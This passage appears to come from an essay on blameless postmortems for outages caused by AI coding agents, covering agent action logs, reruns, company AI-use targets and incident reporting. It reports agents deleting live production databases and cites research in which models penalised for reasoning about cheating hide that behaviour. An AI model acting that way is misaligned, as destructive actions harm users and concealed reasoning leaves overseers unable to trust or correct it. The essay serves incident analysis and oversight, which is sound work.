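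Google has begun to build such records into its tools. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes a rule that agents working on production must log the signals they used, the explanations they considered, their reasons for acting and their confidence. Separate control software records the actions themselves. Google also has an AI system that rebuilds a timeline of engineers' actions from chat messages, notes and commands, which could save postmortem authors a lot of work. If an AI system also drafts the analysis, a person should check it against the logs, since a model reviewing another model's work may make the same mistakes.

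### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Allspaw's method depends on asking the person involved what they expected. Crane asked the agent the same question after the deletion at PocketOS. An engineer can answer from memory, even if that memory is unreliable, but a model questioned afterwards has only the text of the conversation. Its answer is a guess from the same record that the investigators can read. If the session has ended and the record is missing, the answer may have no connection to what happened.

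The reasoning text that many models produce before they act is better evidence, because it comes before anyone knows the outcome. It can show that the agent had labelled a production server as a test server. But Ezell and colleagues warn that this text does not always match the process that led to the action. They also cite research in which penalising a model during training for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. Allspaw feared a similar effect among engineers, though the mechanism is different.

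Investigators can learn more by rerunning the task and changing one condition at a time. If they suspect that the agent confused production with staging, they can label the environment clearly and see whether the deletions stop. This requires the same model version and inputs, so both belong in the record. Investigators can't rerun an engineer's decision in this way, so postmortems of changes made by agents could in this respect be more rigorous than postmortems of changes made by people.

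Protection from blame still matters for the person who gave the agent its task and permissions, because that person knows things that are not in the log, such as why they trusted the agent. The agent doesn't need this protection, since it cannot lose its job, and engineers can criticise the model as harshly as the evidence allows.

### When the mandate is one of the conditions

Some people give that kind of account freely. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent erased the live system, including a database with years of course data. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell what was safe to delete. AWS support helped Grigorev restore the data. He wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and, by letting it plan and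 carry out the changes, had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

An employee who used an agent because of a company target is less free to give a full account. That account might include the sentence "I let the agent do this because my manager tracks how often I use it." The manager may read the postmortem and may also write the employee's performance review. The employee can leave the sentence out without lying, because the excess permissions are enough to explain the outage. Reviewers may not notice the omission, since standard templates include questions about tests and alarms but seldom about targets. Even the framework from Ezell and colleagues has no obvious place for an employer's target, although the aviation scheme they cite has a separate level for organisational influences.

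Such a reference can also disappear later, as the mention of AI-assisted changes did from Amazon's briefing note in March 2026, according to Nolan and Roytburg. If a postmortem system kept earlier drafts and required a reason for removing a contributing condition, people could check whether the removal was a correction.

A single postmortem can rarely prove that a target for AI use contributed to an incident, because nobody knows what the engineer would have done without the target. A pattern across many incidents is more informative. Suppose a company sets monthly targets, and the last week of the month has 25% of the changes but 40% of the failures. Changes made that week fail twice as often as the rest. Month-end deadlines unrelated to AI could also explain this, so the company should compare teams with and without a target. It can do this only if every postmortem records which targets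 applied, even when its author thought they were irrelevant.

People outside the chain of command that set the adoption target are best placed to correct the record. A central reliability team could ask in every review whether the target contributed to the outage, so that no individual engineer has to raise it. If it did, the executive who owns the target should get an action with a due date, just as an engineer would. If the reliability team reports to that executive, the question may need to come from internal audit or the board. At a bank, a regulator could also ask it.

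### Reporting beyond the company

Other companies could learn from these reviews, but few of the useful details become public. The AI Incident Database based its entry on the December incident on four articles and Amazon's statement, so the entry has no logs, model version or list of permissions. It even lists the cost service that failed as one of the AI systems involved. Ezell and colleagues note that such databases can show broad trends but usually lack the evidence to identify causes.

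The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the third draft of the EU's code of practice for these companies asked them to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The reporting requirement would probably not have covered the failure of a cost-tracking service in one region. It also applies to the model's provider, which may never learn that a customer's agent deleted a database.

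*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that agents could report incidents they come across, including those involving other companies' agents, with filters to keep out spurious reports. These reports could reveal failures that no provider sees, but they would need checking against logs, just like an agent's explanation of its own mistakes.

Companies could share more without waiting for regulators, as Railway and Crane did when each published an account of the PocketOS deletion.
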